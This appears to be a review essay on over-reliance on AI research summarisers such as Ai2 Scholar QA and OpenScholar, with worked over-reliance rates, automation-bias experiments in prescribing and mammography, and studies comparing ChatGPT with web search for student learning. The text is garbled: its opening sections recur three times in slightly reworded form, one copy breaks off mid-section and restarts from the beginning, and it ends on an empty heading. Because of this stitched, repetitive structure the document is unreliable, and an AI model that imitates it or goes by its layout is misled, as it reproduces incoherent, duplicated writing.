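# Over-reliance on AI-generated research summaries: how hidden search affects judgements about the literature

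## What AI research summaries are and what over-reliance on them means

An AI research summariser is a program that answers a research question in prose, using papers or web pages it finds. Elicit, Consensus and OpenScholar are examples. A user might ask "Do later school start times improve exam results?" and a few minutes later receive several pages of text with citations. A search agent, which companies also sell as "deep research", works over many rounds. It writes its own queries, reads the results, decides when to stop and then produces a report. Over-reliance means accepting such output when it is wrong or incomplete. Novice researchers (students, or people new to a field) are the obvious group to worry about, because they don't yet know the field's main papers and disputes and so have little to check a summary against.

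A summary can mislead by stating something false or, even if every sentence is true, by leaving out studies that would have changed the reader's mind. A careful reader may catch a false statement, but missing studies are much harder to notice because of how the software works.

### From a question to a cited report

Summarisers of this kind use retrieval-augmented generation. Software first searches a collection for relevant text (retrieval), and a large language model then writes an answer with that text as part of its input. Most companies keep the details private, but researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) described a working system step by step in *Ai2 Scholar QA* (Singh, Chang and colleagues, 2025) and released the code. That system has since become the report writer in Ai2's research assistant, Asta, according to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026).

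Suppose a user enters the school question into Scholar QA. A language model rewrites the question for each of two search indexes and picks out any limits the user set, such as a range of years. The program then searches with the rewritten versions. "Exam results" might become "academic achievement" or "test scores", and each will turn up different papers. The user still sees the original question, and Singh and colleagues don't list a view of the rewritten ones among the interface's features.

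The program then searches two indexes, one of more than 100 million abstracts and one of 285.6 million passages from 11.7 million full-text papers. The full-text papers are all open access, so the search can normally find a paywalled paper only through its abstract. The program fetches up to 256 passages and 20 abstracts, ranking the passages by a weighted mix of similarity in meaning (0.6) and word overlap (0.4). Meanwhile, the user sees a running count of papers and passages.

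A further model then scores each text against the question and keeps the best 50. If the search returned its full 276 texts, 226 of them disappear here. Singh and colleagues chose the scoring model by how well its rankings matched relevance grades from GPT-4o, so "relevant" in practice means relevant in the estimate of another language model. (For an earlier tuning step they compared a similar model's labels with those of human annotators, and found 80% agreement.)

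The program now groups the remaining passages by paper, adds each paper's abstract, and has a language model copy out the quotes relevant to the question. If the model finds nothing useful in a paper, the program drops it. The model therefore writes the report from quotes and abstracts, hardly ever from a whole article. The features described don't include a list showing the user what was left out.

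The model first drafts an outline without using the quotes. The program then assigns quotes to the themes in the outline and writes the sections in order. If a theme has no quotes, the model writes that section from what it learned in training and is instructed to cite "LLM Memory" as the source. An earlier version could use only the retrieved quotes. The team loosened that rule because, when the search found little relevant material, the system discussed the quotes it had and failed to answer the question. I think the label is a decent compromise for users who know what it means, but newcomers may not realize it can mean that the search found nothing relevant.

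## What AI research summaries are and what over-reliance on them means

An AI research summariser is a program that finds papers or web pages and uses them to answer a research question in prose. Elicit, Consensus and OpenScholar are examples. A user types a question such as "Do later school start times improve exam results?" and a few minutes later has several pages of text with citations. A search agent, which companies also sell as "deep research", writes its own queries and reads the results over many rounds, then decides when to stop and write a report. Over-reliance means accepting such output when it is wrong or incomplete. Novice researchers (students, or people new to a field) are the obvious group to worry about, because they know too little about the field's main papers and disputes to check a summary.

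A summary can mislead readers by including a false statement or, even if every sentence is true, by leaving out studies that would have changed their minds. A careful reader may catch a false statement, but omissions are much harder to catch because of how the software works.

### From a question to a cited report

Summarisers of this kind use retrieval-augmented generation. Software first searches a collection for relevant text, and a large language model then writes an answer with that text as part of its input. Most companies keep the details private, but researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) have released the code for a working system. *Ai2 Scholar QA* (Singh, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes that system step by step. It has since evolved into the report writer in Ai2's research assistant, Asta, according to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026).

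Suppose a user enters the school question into Scholar QA. A language model first rewrites the question for each of two search indexes and picks out any limits the user set, such as a range of years. It might change "exam results" to "academic achievement" or "test scores", and the choice may affect which papers the search finds. The interface features that Singh and colleagues list don't include a view of the rewritten queries, so the user knows only the original wording.

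The program then searches two indexes. One holds more than 100 million abstracts, and the other holds 285.6 million passages from 11.7 million open-access papers, so the program can normally find a paywalled paper only through its abstract. It fetches up to 256 passages and 20 abstracts, and ranks the passages by a weighted mix of similarity in meaning (0.6) and overlap in words (0.4). During this stage the user sees a running count of papers and passages.

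A further model then scores each text against the question and keeps the best 50. If the search returned its full 276 texts, 226 of them disappear here. Singh and colleagues chose the scoring model by how well its rankings matched relevance grades from GPT-4o, so "relevant" in practice means relevant in the estimate of another language model. (For a separate tuning step they compared a similar model's labels with those of human annotators, and found 80% agreement.)

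The program then groups the remaining passages by paper, adds each paper's abstract, and has a language model copy out the quotes relevant to the question. If the model finds nothing useful in a paper, the program drops that paper. The model therefore writes the report from excerpts and abstracts, never from a whole article. The interface, as described, does not list what was excluded.

The model first drafts an outline without using the quotes. The program then assigns quotes to the themes in the outline and writes the sections in order. If a theme has no quotes, the model writes that section from its training data and is told to cite "LLM Memory" as the source. An earlier version had to stick to the retrieved quotes. The team loosened this rule because, when the search found little of relevance, the system discussed the quotes it had and failed to answer the question. The label is a decent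 compromise for users who know what it means, but newcomers may not realise that it can mark a place where the search found nothing relevant.

Citations are the most transparent part of the process. Each section first appears as a title, a short summary and a count of sources. The user can expand it and click a citation to see the paper's title and authors, often with the excerpt used for the text. This lets the user check a sentence against its source, but not find out which papers should have been included and weren't.

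Asai, He and colleagues (2024) describe OpenScholar, a system that generates keywords from the question and takes the ten most-cited papers for each, alongside results from its own collection of 45 million papers and from a web search. It then adds citation counts to the relevance scores and allows at most three passages per paper. There are good reasons for these choices, but they favour work that is already well known, and the finished text doesn't show this. OpenScholar also looks for uncited claims after it has written the text, and inserts a supporting citation from the retrieved passages. Readers therefore can't tell from the page whether a citation marks the source a sentence came from or one the program matched to it afterwards.

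Search agents make these hidden choices repeatedly. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research*, a 2026 paper, divides the work into planning queries, gathering information, tracking what has been found, and writing. In the system it describes, one component splits the question into tasks, each with a search query and a note on what to look for. Other components read the documents and merge the findings, and the system then either issues more tasks or starts to write. The choice of when to stop searching also affects which literature is covered, and the user rarely has the means to judge it.

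Anyone can read Ai2's code, so the search is hidden only in the sense that a person reading the report doesn't see any of this. User ratings won't reveal the gaps either. Of the 2,433 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings that Scholar QA received, 85% were positive, but users can't mark a report down for omitting a paper they have never heard of.

### The systematic review as a standard of comparison

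Long before these tools, researchers had an open method for searching the literature: the systematic review, a study of existing studies that follows a stated protocol. Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026), in *Writing literature reviews with AI*, list the classic steps of a literature review: formulate the problem, search, screen the results, assess their quality, extract the data and synthesise them. A summariser does some version of most of these steps, but not quality assessment. The Scholar QA pipeline ranks results only by relevance and does not grade a study's methods.

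The bigger difference is that a published review records how its search was done. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on how people use AI advice, lists its keywords and reports searches of the Scopus database in mid-2025 and the ACM Digital Library in December 2025, for work from 2018 onwards. Raees and Papangelis found 729 results and explain that they narrowed these to 22 papers by excluding preprints, workshop papers, studies without human subjects, and studies without an objective measure of appropriate reliance. A reader who thinks it was a mistake to exclude preprints can rerun the search with them included and see what difference it makes.

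Even a less formal review can include an open account of its search. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) names four databases, gives the search dates, and explains why the review isn't systematic. One person screened the papers and kept no log of individual records, so Sánchez gives no counts of papers found and excluded, explaining that nobody could audit figures reconstructed afterwards.

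This standard is demanding, and a search that is reported can still be a poor one. A student with one free evening wouldn't have met the standard anyway, and would often have used a search engine instead. Search engines don't disclose how they rank papers either, although a results page does leave the lower-ranked papers in view. A record of the search still matters because the choice of papers affects the review. When Lahlou and colleagues gave the same model the same prompt with different selections of papers, they got very different reviews.

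### Trust, reliance and two error rates

Trust is a user's belief that a tool's output is sound. Reliance is what the user does with that output, whether accepting, checking or rejecting it. Human-factors research has long distinguished the two, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes, and they do not always match in practice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A doctoral student who deeply distrusts a summary may still paste it into a draft, and a questionnaire about trust would miss that reliance.

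*The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of AI-assisted information search, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI predictions and under-reliance as rejecting correct ones. Each definition gives a rate:

$$\text{over-reliance}=\frac{\text{wrong outputs accepted}}{\text{wrong outputs shown}}\qquad \text{under-reliance}=\frac{\text{correct outputs rejected}}{\text{correct outputs shown}}$$

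Take a summary with 100 claims, of which 30 are wrong, and a reader who goes through them one by one:

| | Reader accepts | Reader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct claims | 68 | 2 | 70 |
| Wrong claims | 22 | 8 | 30 |

The reader accepted 22 of the 30 wrong claims, so over-reliance is 73%, and rejected 2 of the 70 correct ones, so under-reliance is 3%. Accuracy is 76%, because the reader judged 68 + 8 of the 100 claims correctly. Somebody who accepted everything would score 70%. Reported on its own, the accuracy figure looks like a modest success for human judgement, even though the reader accepted almost three quarters of the errors.

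The comparison also depends on how good the tool is. If the reader's two rates stay the same but only 5 of the 100 claims are wrong, the reader catches 1.3 errors on average but rejects 2.7 correct claims. Accuracy is then about 93.6%, below the 95% for accepting everything. At these rates, the reader's judgement improves accuracy only when more than about 10% of the claims are wrong. People should still check good tools, because one false claim in a thesis may do far more harm than leaving out a true one. We therefore can't judge from a single accuracy figure whether people over-rely.

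Studies don't all use the same denominator to calculate over-reliance. In the formulas that Raees and Papangelis collect, over-reliance is the number of correct initial decisions that people changed to incorrect ones because of the AI's advice, divided by the number of cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. This excludes people who already believed a false claim before the AI repeated it. To calculate it, experimenters have to record people's answers before showing them the advice, as 20 of the 22 studies in the review did. That suits yes-or-no decisions better than literature searches, because a newcomer who asks about school start times, for example, may have no initial answer to change. The simpler rates can still be calculated in such cases, but they sometimes count agreement as reliance, and figures from the two methods shouldn't be compared directly.

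Ibrahim and colleagues discuss another complication, which arises with long text. A paragraph may be partly right, and a reader may accept its general direction while doubting one number in it. To work out either rate for a research summary, someone first has to divide the summary into claims and grade each one.

The rates also cover only the claims that appear in the summary. Suppose 20 studies bear on the school question, and the summariser finds 12 of them (60% coverage) and describes all 12 accurately. There are no wrong claims to accept, so the over-reliance rate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. But if the eight missing studies mostly point the other way, the reader will still get the wrong idea of the evidence.

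### Automation bias, by commission and by omission

Automation bias, a term from older research on automation, is the tendency to give automated output too much weight and contrary information too little. The classic definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes in a discussion of hiring software, describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The same research distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow a wrong instruction, from errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In literature searching, accepting a false claim is an error of commission, and missing what the tool left out is an error of omission.

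*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment on prescribing software, measured both. Correct alerts cut participants' prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect alerting raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give an alert it should have given, participants missed 28.7% more errors than they did with no alerts at all. They seem to have taken the lack of an alert as reassurance. Sánchez reports a similar pattern from an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% unaided and 39% with AI support. The study was small and its test set was deliberately rich in errors, and Sánchez treats the result only as a signal.

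The *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, discusses automation bias in its 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). It describes an experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they held more favourable attitudes towards AI. Both findings plausibly carry over to research summaries, where checking a claim properly means opening a paper and reading it. The report also cites a study in which a chatbot that helped people write shifted their opinions towards the ones it suggested. But Bengio and colleagues add that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, so there is no general figure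 to apply to research summaries.

### The mammography experiment

The clearest measurement of automation bias by level of expertise comes from radiology. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images.

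## What AI research summaries are and what over-reliance on them means

An AI research summariser is a program that answers research questions in prose, using papers or web pages that it finds. Elicit, Consensus and OpenScholar are examples. A user types in a question such as "Do later school start times improve exam results?" and a few minutes later gets several pages of text with citations. A search agent, which companies also sell as "deep research", works over many rounds, writing its own queries, reading the results and deciding when to stop before it produces a report. Over-reliance means accepting such output when it is wrong or incomplete. Novice researchers (students, or people new to a field who don't yet know its main papers and disputes) are the obvious group to worry about, because they have little knowledge to check a summary against.

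A summary can mislead readers even when every sentence is true, by leaving out studies that would have changed their minds. Careful readers might catch a false sentence, but omissions are much harder to notice because of how the software works.

### From a question to a cited report

These summarisers use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection for relevant text and a large language model then writes an answer with that text as part of its input. Most companies keep the details private, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has released the code for a working system, which *Ai2 Scholar QA* (Singh, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes step by step. That system has since evolved into the report writer in Ai2's research assistant, Asta, according to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026).

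Suppose a user enters the school question into Scholar QA. A language model rewrites the question for each of two search indexes and picks out any limits the user set, such as a range of years. "Exam results" might become "academic achievement" or "test scores", and the choice of words may affect which papers turn up. The interface features that Singh and colleagues list don't include a view of the rewritten queries, so the user knows only the original wording.

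The program then searches two indexes. One holds more than 100 million abstracts. The other holds 285.6 million passages from 11.7 million open-access papers, so a search can normally find a paywalled paper only through its abstract. The program fetches up to 256 passages and 20 abstracts, ranking the passages by similarity in meaning (weight 0.6) and word overlap (weight 0.4). Meanwhile, the user sees a running count of papers and passages.

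A further model then scores each text against the question and keeps the best 50. If the search returned its full 276 texts, 226 of them disappear here. Singh and colleagues chose the scoring model by how well its rankings matched relevance grades from GPT-4o, so "relevant" in practice means relevant in the estimate of another language model. (For a separate tuning step they compared a similar model's labels with those of human annotators, and found 80% agreement.)

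The program then groups the remaining passages by paper, adds each paper's abstract, and has a language model copy out the quotes relevant to the question. If the model finds nothing useful in a paper, the program drops that paper. The model therefore writes the report from excerpts and abstracts, never from a whole article. The interface as described does not list what the program dropped.

The model first writes an outline without using the quotes. The program then assigns quotes to the themes in the outline and writes the sections in order. If a theme has no quotes, the model writes that section from what it learned in training and is instructed to cite "LLM Memory" as the source. An earlier version could use only the retrieved quotes. The team loosened this rule because, when the search found little relevant material, the system discussed the quotes it had and failed to answer the question.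 The "LLM Memory" label is a decent compromise for users who know what it means, but new users may not realise that it can mark a section for which the search found nothing.

Citations are the most transparent part of the process. Each section first appears as a title, a short summary and a count of sources. The user can expand it and click a citation to see the paper's title and authors, often with the excerpt used for the text. This lets the user check a sentence against its source, but it doesn't show which papers should have been included and weren't.

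Asai, He and colleagues (2024) described *OpenScholar*, a system that generates keywords from the question and retrieves the ten most-cited papers for each, alongside results from its own collection of 45 million papers and from a web search. It then adds citation counts to the relevance scores and allows at most three passages per paper. There are good reasons for these choices, but they tilt the answer towards work that is already well known, and the finished text doesn't show this. After writing the text, OpenScholar also looks for uncited claims and adds supporting citations from the passages it retrieved. Readers therefore can't tell from the text whether a citation marks the source a sentence came from or one the program matched to it afterwards.

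Search agents make these hidden choices repeatedly. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) divides the work into planning queries, gathering information, tracking what has been found, and writing. In the system it describes, one component splits the question into tasks, each with a search query and a note on what to look for. Other components read the documents and merge the findings, and the system then either issues more tasks or starts to write. Deciding when to stop searching is also a choice about which literature to include, and users can rarely judge whether it was a good one.

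All of this is hidden from a person reading the report, although in Ai2's case anyone can read the code. User ratings won't reveal the gaps either. Scholar QA received 2,433 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and 85% were positive, but users can't mark a report down for omitting a paper they have never heard of.

### The systematic review as a standard of comparison

Long before these tools, researchers had a method for searching the literature openly: the systematic review, a study of existing studies that follows a stated protocol. Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026), in *Writing literature reviews with AI*, list the classic steps of a literature review: formulate the problem, search, screen what the search found, assess its quality, extract the data and synthesise them. A summariser does some version of most of these steps, but not quality assessment. The Scholar QA pipeline, for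 example, ranks by relevance only, and no part of it grades a study's methods.

The bigger difference is that a published review records how its papers were found and chosen. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on how people use AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) list their keywords and report that they searched Scopus in mid-2025 and the ACM Digital Library in December 2025 for work from 2018 onwards. They explain that they narrowed 729 results to 22 papers by excluding preprints, workshop papers, studies without human subjects, and studies without an objective measure of appropriate reliance. A reader who thinks it was a mistake to exclude preprints can rerun the search with them included and see what difference it makes.

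Even a less formal review can include a clear account of its search. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) names four databases, gives the search dates, and explains why the review isn't systematic. One person screened the papers without logging individual records. Sánchez therefore gives no counts of papers found and excluded, reasoning that nobody could audit figures reconstructed afterwards.

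This is a demanding standard, and reporting a search doesn't make it a good one. Without an AI summary, a student with one free evening wouldn't have met it either. They would often have used a search engine, which also has an undisclosed ranking, although its results page leaves the lower-ranked papers in view. A record of the search still matters because the selection of papers can change the review. Lahlou and colleagues gave the same model the same prompt with different selections of papers and got very different reviews.

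### Trust, reliance and two error rates

Human-factors research distinguishes trust from reliance, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes. Trust is a user's belief that a tool's output is sound, while reliance is the user's behaviour in accepting, checking or rejecting that output. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A doctoral student may paste a summary into a draft despite being deeply suspicious of it, and a questionnaire that measured only trust would miss this reliance.

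*The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of AI-assisted information search, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI predictions and under-reliance as rejecting correct ones. Each definition gives a rate:

$$\text{over-reliance}=\frac{\text{wrong outputs accepted}}{\text{wrong outputs shown}}\qquad \text{under-reliance}=\frac{\text{correct outputs rejected}}{\text{correct outputs shown}}$$

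Take a summary with 100 claims, of which 30 are wrong, and a reader who goes through them one by one:

| | Reader accepts | Reader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct claims | 68 | 2 | 70 |
| Wrong claims | 22 | 8 | 30 |

The reader accepted 22 of the 30 incorrect claims, so over-reliance is 73%. They rejected 2 of the 70 correct claims, so under-reliance is 3%. They judged 76 claims correctly (68 + 8), which gives an accuracy of 76%, against 70% for somebody who accepts everything. Reported on its own, the accuracy figure looks like a modest success for human judgement, even though the reader missed almost three quarters of the errors.

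The comparison also depends on how accurate the tool is. If the reader's two rates stay the same but only 5 of the 100 claims are wrong, the reader catches 1.3 errors on average but rejects 2.7 correct claims. Accuracy is then about 93.6%, below the 95% for accepting everything. With these rates, the reader's judgement improves accuracy only when more than about 10% of the claims are wrong. Checking good tools can still be worthwhile, because one false claim in a thesis may do far more harm than one true claim left out. We therefore can't tell from a single accuracy figure whether people over-rely.

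Studies of over-reliance use different denominators. In the formulas that Raees and Papangelis collect, over-reliance is the number of correct initial decisions that people changed to incorrect ones because of the AI's advice, divided by the number of cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. This is meant to exclude people who already believed a false claim before the AI presented it. To calculate this rate, experimenters have to record people's answers before showing them the advice, as 20 of the 22 studies in the review did. This method suits yes-or-no decisions better than literature searches, because a newcomer who asks about school start times may have no initial answer to change. The simpler rates still work for such searches, but they sometimes count mere agreement as reliance.

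Ibrahim and colleagues discuss another complication with long text. A paragraph may be partly right, and a reader may accept its general direction while doubting one number in it. To work out either rate for a research summary, someone first has to divide it into claims and grade each one.

The rates cover only claims that appear in the summary. Suppose 20 studies bear on the school question and the summariser finds 12 of them, a coverage of 60%, and describes all 12 accurately. There are no wrong claims to accept, so the over-reliance rate is undefined (zero divided by zero). If the eight missing studies mostly found the opposite, the reader will still get the wrong idea of the evidence.

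### Automation bias, by commission and by omission

Older research on automation has names for both kinds of failure. Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output too much weight and contrary information too little. The classic definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes in a discussion of hiring software, describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People commit an error of commission when they follow a wrong instruction, and an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In literature searching, commission is accepting a false claim, and omission is missing what the tool left out.

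*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured both in an experiment on prescribing software. Participants made 58.8% fewer prescribing errors when the software's alerts were correct, and 86.6% more when they were incorrect. When the software failed to give a needed alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than they did with no alerts at all. They seem to have taken the lack of an alert as reassurance. Sánchez reports a similar pattern in an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share they caught) was 71% without AI support and 39% with it. The study was small and its test set deliberately included many errors, and Sánchez treats the result only as a signal.

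The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes an experiment on automation bias in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and also when they had more favourable attitudes towards AI. The effect of effort plausibly carries over to research summaries, where checking a claim properly means opening a paper and reading it. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their opinions towards the ones it suggested. But they add that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, so there is no general figure to apply to research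 summaries.

### The mammography experiment

The clearest measurement of automation bias by level of expertise comes from radiology. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images. Each image came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system some credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong, the same 30% as in the worked example above. The group sizes below come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the journal's publisher.

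| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the groups, from beginners to radiologists with 15 years of experience, scored within three percentage points of each other. Experience made more difference when the suggestions were wrong, but even the very experienced group's score fell by almost 37 points.

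The figures only approximate over-reliance rates. BI-RADS has several categories, so a radiologist can reject the suggested one and still pick another wrong one. The 80.2% error rate among inexperienced readers is therefore an upper limit on their over-reliance. The study also didn't include a comparison with radiologists reading without AI, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The readers might have misread some of those mammograms even without AI.

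A smaller experiment with brain scans includes that comparison. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of a set of scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% when the AI marked false aneurysms on them. The rate fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so it is still unclear whether expertise removes the effect or only weakens it. In both experiments, beginners were the most susceptible.

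It is unclear how much of this applies to literature searching. Sánchez notes that the experiment's error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use and that the readings had no clinical consequences. The tasks also differ. A mammogram gets one rating on a fixed scale, whereas a research summary contains dozens of claims, many of them partly true. An "inexperienced" radiologist is still a trained doctor, but a student may know next to nothing about the topic of a search. A person writing a literature review can also put the summary aside, look up a paper or ask a supervisor, none of which the radiologists could do during a reading.

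However, the difference that seems most important suggests that over-reliance could well be worse with literature than with mammograms. The radiologists saw each wrong suggestion beside the image that contradicted it, and most of them still followed it. Someone reading a research summary has to go and find the evidence, and if the search never returned a paper, nothing from that paper is on the screen to contradict the tool. The extra time and freedom to check could instead make over-reliance milder. The mammography experiment can't settle which is true, because nobody in it was searching for anything.

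## Students who research a question with AI

Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024), in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, ran an early experiment in which people had to search. In spring 2023 they asked 91 students at a German university to advise an imaginary friend, Paul, about sunscreens with mineral nanoparticles (tiny particles of zinc oxide and titanium dioxide). Paul sees their advantages but worries that they might harm his health, which scientists haven't settled. The researchers randomly assigned 47 students to use Google and 44 to use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 and answered from its training data. The students had exactly 20 minutes to research the question. Each then wrote Paul a recommendation with reasons, without looking back at web pages or chats. The researchers had excluded students of medicine, pharmacy and biology, so most participants were probably new to the topic.

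Before writing, the students rated their mental effort on seven-point scales. The ChatGPT group found the material less complex (3.16 against 4.43) and had less trouble picking out what mattered (3.00 against 3.96). They also reported putting less effort into connecting ideas and making sense of them (3.14 against 4.79).

Two raters then counted how many of seven relevant points each student made, such as that a coating can reduce the risk, or that sprays are riskier because people might inhale the particles. The Google group averaged 1.87 points and the ChatGPT group 1.20. No student made more than four. Stadler and colleagues call the ChatGPT group's reasoning lower in quality, but the score only counts reasons, without measuring whether they are correct or fit together. Students earned a point for writing that the risks are low, and also for writing that they are high or uncertain.

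In the ChatGPT group, 28 of 44 students (64%) recommended the sunscreen, compared with 24 of 47 (51%) in the Google group. Stadler and colleagues found no significant difference in the spread of recommendations, and they take this as evidence against the worry that chatbots narrow people's views. The sample is too small to support that conclusion. A rough 95% confidence interval for the 13-point gap runs from −8 to +33 points, so ChatGPT might have changed many students' conclusions or none. The experiment measured effort and the final judgement, but not trust or reliance, because the researchers did not record whether ChatGPT's answers were accurate or whether students checked them.

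It is also unclear why the ChatGPT group gave fewer reasons. In an exploratory analysis, the difference in sense-making effort statistically accounted for the difference in reasons, which fits the idea that students learn less when a tool does the work for them. But the researchers' sample question for this kind of effort is whether it was difficult to connect the content, so a low score could mean that ChatGPT's explanations were clear. The researchers didn't examine the search logs, so they can't say what either group read, and the ChatGPT group may have come across fewer of the seven points.

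### Did the AI group see less information?

In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), Melumad and Yun tested this explanation directly in seven experiments with a total of 10,462 participants. Hedrih describes the first experiment in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (2026). In it, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden, read about the subject using either Google or ChatGPT, and then wrote the friend some advice.

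In *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, Melumad (2025) found that people who used AI summaries spent less time learning, felt they had learned less, and wrote shorter and more generic advice than people who searched Google. Readers, who didn't know which tool the writers had used, found the AI users' advice less helpful and were less likely to adopt it.

In the second experiment, 1,979 participants each typed a single query and received results that the researchers had prepared in advance. Everyone got the same facts, either as a series of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary, but the summary group still gained shallower knowledge. People who got links may not have opened them all, and so may have read fewer of the facts. That would normally leave them knowing less, so it can't easily explain why they did better.

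Another experiment used only Google and compared ordinary results with Google's AI Overview, the generated summary that appears above them. The difference remained, as it did when a specialised GPT model gave live web links alongside its answers. The result with links is the most relevant to AI research summarisers, since nearly all of them provide citations. Melumad writes that people who already had a summary weren't motivated to go to the original sources.

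Melumad and Yun measured learning, mostly through participants' own reports and the advice they wrote. They didn't plant errors and count how many participants accepted them, so the experiments don't measure over-reliance. Hedrih adds that the participants were paid the same however good their advice was. Someone writing a thesis has more reason to open the links than they did.

In everyday use, the information probably differs as well. Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026), in *Learning by Chatting?*, had people learn about nutrition and meal planning for eight days, using either ChatGPT or Google. The Google group added "-ai" to every query to remove the AI Overview, and the researchers checked this with screenshots. Everyone took a knowledge test before and after. The ChatGPT group learned less on average, especially on questions that required applying or evaluating ideas, such as judging the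 nutritional quality of two meal plans.

Mittal and colleagues conclude from the diaries that ChatGPT tended to supply ready-made solutions more than general principles, and that the chat format may have led people to ask narrower questions. Participants also let ChatGPT choose much of the information and felt less in control as a result. These findings are consistent with the AI group seeing less of the subject. But the experiment changed the format and the information together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

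People searching the same collection of sources can still take different evidence from it. In *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring* (2026), a study of academic search, both groups could search an academic library and Wikipedia. In the first session, the groups saved similar proportions from each source. When they resumed the task later, the people whose tool offered AI summaries and fact-checking saved significantly more from Wikipedia. One interpretation in the paper is that the summaries drew attention to specific claims, which are easiest to check in an encyclopaedia.

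The rival explanation is therefore incomplete, because a summary can weaken learning even when the facts are the same. It is probably still partly right, and it may matter more for literature searches, where the tool determines which papers a newcomer hears about.

### Experiments in which AI did no harm

*Search or Chat?* (Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues, 2026) compared a search engine with a chatbot running GPT-5 mini. The 194 online participants each researched one of four debated statements, such as that students should have to wear school uniforms. They listed arguments for and against the statement before and after using the tool, then explained their own position. The researchers had predicted that chatbot users would come up with fewer new arguments and reason less critically, but they found no significant difference in either.

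If the two groups were about equal in size, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. Stadler and colleagues' groups differed in their reasons by about 0.7 standard deviations. This experiment would probably have detected a difference that large, but could easily have missed a smaller one. The topics may also explain the result. Most adults have already heard the arguments about school uniforms, so they have less to learn from a tool about uniforms than about nanoparticles.

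The measurements have some weaknesses too. Yu and colleagues had planned to subtract the number of arguments people gave before the task from the number they gave afterwards, but most people didn't repeat their earlier arguments, so the researchers counted new ones instead. GPT-5 mini did most of the scoring. Its scores agreed closely with a researcher's, but the comparison covered only 20 responses.

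In Contractor and Reyes (2026), *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, AI helped students learn. Undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic under supervision and wrote an essay about it, with or without off-the-shelf generative AI. They then took one test immediately and another a week later, both without help. Students with AI access scored higher on the first test and kept a smaller advantage on the second. The March 2026 version of the study puts the gain at 0.25 standard deviations. The gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them.

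These studies may disagree partly because their participants spent their time differently. Melumad and Yun's AI users spent less time learning and learned less. In the essay experiment, students with AI moved time from writing to reading and searching, and learned more. Yu and colleagues' chatbot users spent longer with their tool than the search-engine users did, and did no worse. Stadler and colleagues' result fits this explanation less well, because both of their groups had the same 20 minutes, although they suspect that some ChatGPT users finished well before the end. None of these experiments varied reading time on its own, so this explanation is only a plausible guess. If it is right, summaries do the most damage when students think they have finished reading because they have read one.

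### Accepting wrong answers

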